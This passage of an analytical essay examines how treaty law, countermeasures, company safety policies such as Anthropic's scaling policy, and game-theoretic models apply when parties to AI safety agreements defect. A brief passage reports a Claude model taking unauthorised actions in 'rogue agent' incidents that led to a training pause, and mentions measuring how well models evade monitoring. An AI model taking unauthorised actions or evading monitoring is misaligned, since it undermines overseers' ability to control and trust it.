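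Customary law may impose such a duty. In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice found that states' duties under customary law are the same whether or not they belong to the climate treaties, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* explains that one of these is the duty to prevent significant harm across borders, which states owe to the international community as a whole. The court was considering greenhouse gases, and it is uncertain whether the same duty covers a state that lets its developers release untested AI models. If it does, Arden would have to keep testing even if the whole treaty collapsed.

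Under an exception in Article 60, a state may not respond to another's breach of a treaty "of a humanitarian character" by suspending provisions that protect people, particularly bans on reprisals against them. Delegates at the Vienna conference added this exception by 88 votes to none, with seven abstentions. A prisoner of war has breached nothing, so his protection should not depend on his government's conduct. The same reasoning applies to the people whom model testing protects, but the exception probably doesn't cover them, since an AI treaty would resemble an arms control treaty more than the Geneva Conventions. Negotiators could avoid the question by stating in the treaty that testing duties continue after a breach, because a treaty's own terms on breach override Article 60.

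### States that stay out, leave or can't comply

Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state without its consent. A non-participant can therefore train models of any size without breaching the cap. Its conduct gives Arden no ground for release under Article 60, even if that conduct is more dangerous than anything Brenia has done.

Arden might instead plead a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62. This plea requires that the parties did not foresee the change, that the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and that the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Governments that negotiate an AI treaty now could hardly claim later that they had not foreseen developers in other countries.

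One party's lawful withdrawal does not release the others either. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, it stays in force even if fewer parties remain than it needed to enter into force. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, a party generally can't leave unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must then give twelve months' notice. The withdrawal clause is therefore one of the most important parts of any AI treaty.

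A party that is unable to comply may be excused by force majeure, which applies when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond the state's control makes performance materially impossible. An earthquake that destroyed Dara's only testing laboratory might qualify. A shortage of trained evaluators probably would not, because Dara knew about it when it signed. A state that pleads force majeure must prove it, and its duty resumes as soon as the obstacle is gone.

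### Reparation and countermeasures

Article 60 concerns the future of the treaty. The Commission set out what a state owes for breaking its obligations in separate articles, reprinted in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). These articles cover every breach, material or not, and courts and governments rely on them widely even though they are not a treaty.

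After its secret training run, Brenia would still have to observe the cap. It would also have to stop any continuing breach, assure the others that it wouldn't repeat the breach if circumstances required, and make full reparation for the injury. Reparation begins with restitution, restoring the earlier situation, perhaps by deleting the model. If Brenia has already published the model, it can't retrieve every copy and must compensate the others for the damage that remains. The compensation could include some of what Arden reasonably spent on protecting itself, which would give legal force to part of Arden's moral claim. For injuries that money can't repair, Brenia might owe an apology.

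Compensation covers only damage that can be valued in money. If Brenia's model exposes a hundred million people to danger for a year but no harm results, there may be little to claim. The Commission acknowledges that a breach of an interdependent obligation can injure every party without causing any of them quantifiable damage. The injured parties can still demand that the breach end.

Arden can take countermeasures to bring Brenia back into compliance, but not to punish it. This means temporarily withholding something it owes Brenia, which would normally be unlawful but is justified by Brenia's breach. Arden must first call on Brenia to comply, announce what it intends to do and offer to negotiate, though it can skip the announcement and offer if it needs to act urgently to preserve its rights. It should choose measures it can reverse where possible, and must end them once Brenia has complied.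 It must also suspend them if the breach has stopped and the dispute is before a court that can bind both sides, unless Brenia obstructs the proceedings.

Countermeasures must also be proportionate, but they need not be identical to the breach. In the Air Service Agreement arbitration of 1978, France had stopped Pan Am from switching to smaller aircraft in London on its flights from the American west coast. The United States responded with an order suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The order hurt the French carriers more, but the tribunal accepted it as proportionate because the dispute involved a principle that mattered across American air transport policy. In the Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros case, Hungary had unlawfully abandoned a joint dam project on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting the river. The International Court of Justice ruled this disproportionate because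 it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water.

A state taking countermeasures must still meet some obligations, whatever the other side has done. It may not threaten or use force, violate fundamental human rights or take reprisals that humanitarian law forbids. It must also respect peremptory norms, the most basic rules of international law, such as the bans on genocide and slavery. Finally, it must respect the inviolability of diplomats and follow any agreed procedure for settling the dispute.

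Under these rules Arden could stop sending Brenia its test results, but it could not stop testing. Cove and Dara also have a right to that testing, and a countermeasure against Brenia does not excuse Arden from its obligations to them. Releasing an untested model for download also could not be reversed. The compute cap raises the same difficulty, because Arden owes compliance to Cove and Dara as well. To exceed the cap, Arden would have to rely instead on Article 60's rule for interdependent obligations.

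If Arden acts and Brenia turns out not to have breached the treaty, Arden becomes the wrongdoer and may owe reparation itself, so it needs good evidence first.

The closest precedent for a reporting duty is New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending the treaty. In June the US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) called the suspension legally invalid and maintained that Russia was still bound. Arms Control Today's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal* reports that the United States, which had already stopped the treaty's twice-yearly data exchange, also stopped sharing routine notifications about its weapons and data from missile launches, and stopped allowing inspections on its territory. But it kept to the treaty's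 central limits on weapons. By taking countermeasures instead of suspending the treaty, the United States could keep insisting that Russia had to comply with it.

Arden could copy this by withholding its chip reports from Brenia while observing the cap. But this kind of retaliation leaves everyone knowing less. Deep Cuts' *New START's Uncertain Future* warned that without notifications and inspections, each side would become less confident over time that the other was respecting the limit on deployed warheads. Confidence in a cap on training compute would probably fall sooner, because outsiders can't tell from looking at a building how its chips are being used.

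Cove and Dara also have rights, even if the breach does not injure them individually. When an obligation protects a collective interest, any state in the group may demand that the breach stop and that the victims receive reparation. It is controversial whether an uninjured state may also take countermeasures, and the Commission left the question open because there was so little state practice.

### Whether the law ever requires more

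Neither the Vienna Convention nor the articles on state responsibility contains a general rule that compliant states must do more because another state has breached. If Brenia exceeds the cap, Arden's limit does not fall to compensate. Brenia bears all the new obligations, much as Miller argues that those who caused the remaining injustice are responsible for it.

The Commission also declined to include the opposite principle, that one side's failure to perform always excuses the other's. It regarded this as a feature of certain mutual obligations, such as the bargain over the plants, rather than a general excuse.

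Article 41 of the Commission's articles comes nearest to requiring extra effort. When a state commits a gross or systematic breach of a peremptory norm, all states must cooperate to end it by lawful means, whether or not it affects them. They must also refuse to recognise the resulting situation as lawful or help to maintain it. After Iraq declared its annexation of Kuwait in 1990, for example, no state recognised it. But the Commission was unsure whether the duty to cooperate was already part of general international law or was a proposal for developing it. Skipping a model test or exceeding a compute cap would not breach a peremptory norm. An AI-assisted war of aggression would breach one, but because of the aggression rather than the use of AI.

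A more practical rule is in Article 16, which makes a state responsible if it knowingly helps another state commit a wrongful act, provided the act would also be wrongful if the helper did it. If Arden sells Brenia chips knowing that they are for a training run above the cap, it may share responsibility for the breach. Arden would then have to stop the sales, but it would not have to take on any of Brenia's work.

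The court's climate opinion also describes a duty to cooperate. According to UNRIC's *Climate*, a summary by the UN's information centre for Western Europe, the duty particularly concerns finance, technology transfer and support for the most vulnerable countries. If a similar duty applied to AI, Arden might have to help Dara train evaluators. It would owe that help because Dara needed it, whether or not Brenia had defected.

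Arden's own duty to prevent harm might also require more in practice, such as extra tests of how its models respond to Brenia's untested ones. A state that wants a firmer guarantee must negotiate a clause dividing a defector's share among the remaining parties.

### How the INF Treaty ended

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the best-known recent case of a state claiming release because of another's breach. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* (2019). Their right to inspect each other's sites ended in 2001.

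In July 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, and repeated the accusation every year until 2018. American officials said in 2017 that Russia had begun to deploy the missile, known as the 9M729. Russia first denied that the missile existed, then acknowledged it but said its range was too short to fall under the ban.

A state can exploit the details of a limit, as the United States accused Russia of doing. The treaty allowed tests from a fixed launcher at ranges beyond 500 kilometres if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, and tests from a mobile launcher at shorter ranges. The US director of national intelligence said that Russia had tested the same missile both ways and so developed a banned weapon through tests that looked legal. A developer might similarly keep each of several training runs below a compute cap and then combine the results.

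Russia made its own accusations. It argued that American missile-defence launchers in Europe could also fire cruise missiles, that American missile-defence tests used targets resembling banned missiles, and that American armed drones were equivalent to ground-launched cruise missiles. In December 2018 a Russian official said that Moscow was ready to discuss mutual inspections. The two sides met three more times without result.

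The United States kept complying with the treaty for more than four years after it came to believe Russia was in breach. During that time it imposed economic penalties and started research on a missile that the treaty barred it from testing. In December 2018 it declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply. On 2 February 2019 it suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal.

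*United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019), a note in the American Journal of International Law, sets out separate legal grounds for the US suspension of the treaty and its withdrawal. The suspension relied on customary law, in a form close to Article 60, so it was lawful only if Russia had committed a material breach. The United States withdrew under the treaty's exit clause, which let a party leave if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests". It cited Russia's violations as those events but did not have to prove them to anyone, so the treaty could end without a ruling on who had broken it.

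President Trump said the United States could not be the only country bound by the treaty. This is the argument from interdependence, a natural one for a ban on weapons. But when he announced in October 2018 that he planned to leave, he also cited China's missiles, which the treaty did not cover. The day after the treaty ended, his defence secretary, Mark Esper, said he favoured soon placing missiles of the type it had banned in Asia. Russia had complained for years that the treaty denied it weapons its neighbours could have. The breach gave the United States a legal ground for leaving a treaty that both parties had other reasons to dislike.

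Russia blamed the United States alone. Its foreign ministry said Russia had offered more openness than the treaty required and that Washington wanted to be free to build more missiles. Putin announced Russia's suspension on the same day as the American one, and on 4 March he signed a decree ending Russia's participation. When the American withdrawal took effect on 2 August, Moscow again said the treaty had ended on American initiative, as TASS's *Pompeo says US quits INF Treaty* (2019) reported.

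The countries most exposed to the missiles had little say in the treaty's collapse. Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, called the collapse unavoidable after years of Russian violations, but noted that America and Russia had cancelled a treaty essentially designed for Europe. "And we are left sitting there," she said. Smaller states could be in the same position if the two leading AI powers released each other from a compute cap.

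### Why voluntary pledges need no release

After the treaty ended, Russia promised not to deploy the banned missiles in any region until American ones were actually deployed there, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*. When Russia dropped the promise in August 2025, its foreign ministry said only that the situation was "developing towards the actual deployment" of American missiles in Europe and the Asia-Pacific, as quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *Russia abandons moratorium on deployment of short, intermediate-range missiles*. Under a treaty, other governments could have disputed whether this met the condition, but the pledge was voluntary, so Russia could announce that it no longer applied.

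The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary too, and their parties are companies, which the Vienna Convention does not cover. A signatory that wants to stop testing has no treaty obligation to suspend, so it does not need to prove that a rival broke its commitments first. Mistral's failure to publish a framework also gives the other signatories no right to take countermeasures, though the law of treaties does not stop them from refusing to work with it.

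The Seoul companies made their pledges to governments and the public as well as to each other, so one company's default doesn't morally release the rest the way it would if they had promised only each other. The people whom a dangerous model could harm have done nothing to forfeit the protection.

Some practical pressures also help keep companies to such pledges. A company that has to explain a change of approach in public may be reluctant to tell its customers, staff and regulators that it has become less careful. If it claims to run tests that it has dropped, it may also break domestic laws against misleading customers or investors. These pressures are uneven, and they were not enough to change Mistral's behaviour.

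Domestic law is firmer, because a developer required to test a model under the EU AI Act must do so even if its rivals don't test theirs.

Governments need to be more careful than companies about what they announce, because a state can bind itself by a public declaration if it intends to. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France was bound by its statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, although it had signed no treaty to that effect. A government that promised in similar terms to keep its developers below a compute cap might need a legal ground to withdraw the promise.

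## Company safety policies that depend on what competitors do

A company can drop voluntary pledges without anyone's permission. Some developers have still stated in advance how they will respond if rivals take fewer precautions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has changed its position on this twice since 2023, each time making its promises depend more on what its competitors do.

### How Anthropic's exception became its starting point

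Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, the policy was the first framework of its kind, and eleven other companies had adopted similar ones by early 2026. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each level required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place before its models reached that level.

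The promise had an exception. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a "clearly bad actor" scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI could help to stop it. The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception considerably. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, even if that developer was not malicious and no catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic said it would then invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the danger, which would have partly replaced its own dropped safety effort with an effort to bind all developers.

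In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself a similar option to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This trigger comes later than Anthropic's did, because a rival can pass a threshold well before it releases a system.

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July lists what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors alongside what it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. For example, if models could replace the few experts able to develop new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry, under which even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal a model or get around its safeguards.

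Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and would lower them only if competitors fell short. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them only if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change affects future safeguards, and Anthropic did not lower any it already had.

The recommended level of security also depends on who has joined. If a credible safety regime covered some developers, Anthropic would require them to protect their models only from the strongest attackers outside the regime, not from one another. A non-participant that could plausibly steal the members' models therefore adds to their security burden.

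### The collective-action argument

Anthropic argues that the total risk from AI depends on several developers, so one company can't make the world safe by being careful. It says that if one company paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

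Holding back alone can raise or lower the risk, so the argument against it works only if Anthropic is more careful than whoever would overtake it and a delay would make it fall far enough behind to matter. Anthropic is not an impartial judge of how careful it is.

Williams and Freund agree that the collective-action problem is real, but they argue that a company which sees regulation as the solution should campaign for it harder than Anthropic has. They also point to promises that Anthropic could easily have made unconditionally, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. Neither promise would give a rival much advantage, so the collective-action problem doesn't explain why Anthropic didn't make them.

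The policy lets Anthropic justify going ahead partly by "marginal risk analysis", the argument that its own systems add relatively little to the danger other developers create anyway. But every developer can make this argument. Suppose five developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 9.6%, and if one of them stopped, it would still be 7.8%. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would remove less than two percentage points, but if all five go ahead for that reason, the total stays at 9.6%. If the risk instead comes from a hidden flaw that all their models share, one developer stopping alone would not reduce it at all.

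Anthropic has put some checks on this reasoning. If it relies on marginal risk while the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument is a major factor in the decision, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report. Williams and Freund doubt that a company would provoke much reaction by admitting to unacceptable risk in a report that also defends a release. Actually pausing would be a more credible warning, and might push governments to act.

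They still prefer the rewrite to the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and fallen behind, or kept the promise and used the exception. Relying on the exception would have given it a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. Under the old policy, Anthropic also had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the required safeguards were so expensive. The rewrite doesn't entirely remove that incentive, since crossing the highest threshold can still require the company to delay.

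Williams and Freund thought a pause was unlikely even under the old rules, so the removal of the commitment to pause troubled them less than it did some others. They worry more that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more about their risks in return.

### When Anthropic promises to delay

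An appendix to the policy describes three situations in which Anthropic's duties depend on its competitors. Two of them include a promise to delay.

| Situation | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, while it believes it has a significant lead |
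| Its competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, as needed, until it does so |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

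Anthropic counts a model as "highly capable" if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic does not promise to delay models that meet neither test.

The second test may be close to being met. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR's researchers attributed much of the speed-up to AI itself. Anthropic's policy uses a slightly different measure, which covers overall capabilities and compares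 the pace with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed significantly to the research.

The promises don't cover the case that most concerns compliant parties, in which a careless competitor has nearly caught up. The first promise does not apply because Anthropic no longer has a clear lead. The second applies only if every competitor is careful, so one careless company is enough to rule it out, even if all the others are doing everything Anthropic recommends. That leaves the list of things Anthropic plans to do anyway and a statement that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it may do so.

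The first promise can also lapse. If Anthropic leads by three months but needs five to make its models safe enough, it will lose its lead before the work is finished unless its rivals slow down too, and the promise will then end. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement.

### Why two firms can settle at either high or low safety

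Suppose firms A and B each choose between strong and basic safeguards. Strong safeguards are expensive, but both firms would be better off if both had them. The invented numbers below show what each firm gains.

| | B has strong safeguards | B has basic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **A has strong safeguards** | A: 4, B: 4 | A: 0, B: 3 |
| **A has basic safeguards** | A: 3, B: 0 | A: 2, B: 2 |

If firm B has strong safeguards, firm A gets a payoff of 4 by matching them and 3 by having only basic ones. If B has basic safeguards, A gets 0 by adopting strong ones and 2 by keeping to basic ones. Each firm does best by copying the other, so neither gains by switching alone when both have strong safeguards or both have basic ones. They can therefore get stuck with 2 each, although both would prefer 4. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

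A's choice therefore depends on *q*, the probability it assigns to B having strong safeguards. A's expected payoff is 4*q* from strong safeguards and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or *q* + 2, from basic ones, so strong safeguards are better only if *q* is more than two thirds. If each firm thinks the other is 60% likely to have strong safeguards, both will choose basic ones, even though each would choose strong ones if it were sure the other would too.

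A written policy can change that outcome, depending on its baseline. Suppose a firm departs from its baseline only when it is at least 90% sure about its rival. If the rule is "strong unless the rival is careless", a firm that is 60% confident that its rival is careful keeps its strong safeguards. If the rule is "basic unless the rival is careful", the same firm stays at basic. Two firms with the first rule will settle at high safety and two with the second at low safety, although a fully informed firm would act the same way under either rule.

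A rule that requires a firm to be confident that all its competitors are careful is harder to satisfy when there are more of them. If a firm has four competitors and is 90% sure that each one is careful, the chance that all four are careful is about 66%, assuming their choices are independent. Anthropic's second promise to delay is a rule of this kind, since it requires strong evidence about all of its relevant competitors.

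A mistake can also undo strong safeguards at both firms. If A wrongly concludes that B has cut its safeguards, A will cut its own. B will see this and follow, making A's belief true. To get back, one firm has to restore its safeguards first and accept a payoff of 0 instead of 2 until the other responds.

Anthropic's first and third promises partly address this problem. A firm with a clear lead agrees to adopt safeguards first, and its competitors then adopt any that are easy to copy. More burdensome safeguards need further support, such as inspectors who can tell each firm what its competitors are doing, or a regulator who requires strong safeguards from all of them.

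The example also assumes that a firm gains less from being the only careless one than from matching a careful rival. If it gained more, the firms would be back in a prisoner's dilemma, and a firm that had promised to match a careful rival would be tempted to break that promise.

### Anthropic's delay of its next model

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had unilaterally delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, "from November to January", according to the passage of his essay quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to better protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour fits human intentions. ABC News adds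 that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

The announcement covers the pretraining of one model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

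The November delay is also separate from an earlier pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. OpenAI had already disclosed a similar pause. Neither company was stopping, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Amodei says no incident prompted the delay in November.

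Nothing in the appendix seems to have required the November delay. Amodei describes a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which doesn't sound like the clear lead that the first promise requires. He also did not make the delay conditional on rivals slowing down. Anthropic therefore appears to have done more than its written rules required, and Amodei considers the sacrifice very substantial. Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead. The decision suggests that a leading developer can manage a modest delay alone, but it isn't evidence that one could manage the much longer delay that a serious danger might require.

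One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the delay is real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend these weeks on later stages of their training anyway. Another replies that Anthropic has also moved a significant number of researchers from improving its models' capabilities to safety work, which would be a large sacrifice to make for a pretence. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the company's original schedule. Investors were not alarmed, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, but one day's trading is weak evidence of how they would react to a longer delay.

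Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic is also adopting an experimental waiting period. After training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei presents this as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

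Amodei hopes that competitors will copy such measures. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and gives recruitment as an example. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and those companies soon take more interest in the practice. He accepts that the method works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field.

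Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example leads others to compete on capabilities as well as on safety. That tradeoff is bad if the safety standard at the "top" is still inadequate, as Mowshowitz thinks it is. Amodei concedes that a company in second place can also set an example, so setting an example doesn't by itself justify staying in front.

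In addition to leading by example, Amodei wants legislation to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. A careful company covered by such a law would not have to guess what its domestic rivals were doing.

### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

In June 2026, Anthropic said the world should have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. OpenAI argued in response that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must set the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that the companies agree on limits themselves.

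Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would commit not to train past a common limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. The milestone might be a replacement for today's method of checking models' written reasoning. Further limits would follow. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their second principle is that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses this as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. It would certainly amount to that if each company could decide for itself whether its safeguards were sufficient.

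Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants to base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other measurements. A model reads text in pieces called tokens and gives each possible next token a probability. If the tokens that actually came next had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the log-perplexity is

−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*.

Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the right token a 50% probability would score 0.69. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's test.

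Developers would have little time to agree. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. If developers disagreed by 0.02 over where to put the limit, a model improving at the newer rate would cross that gap in about seven weeks, roughly the length of Anthropic's whole delay. At the older rate, it would have taken eleven months.

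Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that the measure is also hard to compare across companies. Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, with a total of 2 units of log-perplexity. A company that splits the word into two tokens reports 1 per token, while one that splits it into four reports 0.5. The second company would look much closer to the limit, although its model is no better. Measuring per character on the same text would avoid this.

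Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures in return for OpenAI's and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that log-perplexity, which he calls pretraining loss, has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), describes these drawbacks.

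First, the measure does not account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn from rewards to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first.

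Kaplan's second objection is that companies can manipulate the measure. By adjusting how it trains a model, a company could easily make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. A company that broke the agreement could then appear to comply, while the others continued to hold back under an agreement that had effectively ended.

The third objection is that if the limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, a form of leakage. Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning is more likely than pretraining to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

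Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as a measure but also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise welcomes perplexity as one measure among several. He quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. If so, a treaty that capped only the size of training runs would allow models to become more dangerous every year even if every party complied.

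Even with a perfect measure, the companies would have to decide what happens when one crosses the limit. If each promise holds only while everyone complies, the first company to cross the limit releases all the others, and they could settle at low safety like the two firms in the example. If the promises hold even when another company breaks its own, each company is making the kind of unilateral commitment to pause that Anthropic gave up in February.

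## Treaty terms that decide who joins and what they owe

Governments negotiating an AI treaty must also choose between unconditional promises and promises that depend on what others do. Scott Barrett's work on environmental treaties explains why conditional promises help sustain an agreement. This is a difficulty for the view that compliant parties should do more when others fall short.

### Agreements that enforce themselves

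No world government exists to make states join a treaty or stay in one, so Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asks which agreements states would keep out of self-interest. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) sets out the usual test. An agreement is internally stable if no member would do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining. Economists first applied this test in 1983 to price-fixing cartels, where a firm outside the cartel benefits from the high price without cutting its own output.

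Barrett (1998) gives a simple version of the problem in *A Theory of International Cooperation*. Suppose there are ten identical states, and contributing to safety costs a state 3.5 units but gives every state, including the contributor, 1 unit. If *z* states contribute, each contributor gets *z* − 3.5 and every other state gets *z*. A state that contributes alone loses 2.5, but if all ten contribute, each gains 6.5.

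The states first choose whether to join an agreement. The members then decide together whether to contribute, according to what is best for them as a group. Outsiders decide separately, and none of them contributes.

| Number of members | Each member's gain if all members contribute | Each outsider's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | no outsiders |

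In a coalition of three, members would lose by contributing, so they don't, and everyone gets 0. In a coalition of four, each member gains 0.5, so they contribute. If one of the four leaves, the other three stop contributing and the leaver's gain falls from 0.5 to 0, so nobody leaves. A fifth member would leave, because the other four would keep contributing and its gain would rise from 1.5 to 4. For the same reason, no outsider joins the four. The coalition settles at four members, and each of the six outsiders gains eight times as much as a member.

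The ten states together gain 26, compared with 65 if all contributed. In this example, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the cost of contributing.

| Cost of contributing | Members in the stable coalition | Total gain | Total gain if all ten contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 17 | 85 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 26 | 65 |
| 6.5 | 7 | 24.5 | 35 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Barrett concludes that a large number of states can sustain full cooperation only when they have little to gain from it. If contributing is a small burden compared with what it achieves, a few members will keep contributing without the rest, and the rest have less reason to contribute because they know this.

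Barrett gets the same limit of four when the states face the choice repeatedly. A state that fails to contribute in one round has to contribute alone in the next, while the others contribute nothing and gain 1 each. With four states in the agreement, forgiving the defector at once would give each of the others only 0.5, so they prefer to punish it. With five, forgiveness would give each of them 1.5, so they would forgive the defector, and it can expect them to do so.

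The model assumes that all states are alike and can see what the others do. Real states differ, but their differences don't necessarily make a treaty more effective. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* cites work by Pavlova and de Zeeuw in which large coalitions form only if they include countries that contribute little to the common good. Similarly, a hundred states with no frontier developers could sign an AI treaty that changes very little.

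Barrett also argues that free-riding by outsiders is a harder problem than cheating by members. The worst a member can do by cheating is contribute nothing, which is what it would do outside the treaty. An agreement that makes leaving unattractive therefore makes open cheating unattractive too, though not necessarily secret cheating.

### The conflict with taking up the slack

The coalition of four holds together because the remaining three would stop contributing if one left. Suppose instead that all four know the others would cover a leaver's contribution in equal parts. Each of the remaining three would then spend about 4.67 and get back 4, while the leaver would get 4 without spending anything, compared with 0.5 if it had stayed. This is Chahboun's worry that a duty to do more rewards whoever defects first. Even if the three only continued their own contributions, the leaver would get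 3.

However, the three would do a lot of harm by stopping. Each would save only 0.5, or 1.5 in total, while each of the other seven states would lose 3, or 21 in total. Six of those seven never promised anything. The members in Barrett's model ignore this harm because they count only their own gains. If the units stood for lives at risk, Stemplowska and Schwenkenbecher would probably say that the three must continue.

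A state's threat to exceed a cap on AI training if others do is also hard to believe, because training larger models would endanger its own people. The more dangerous it thinks those models are, the less its rivals will expect it to build them in response.

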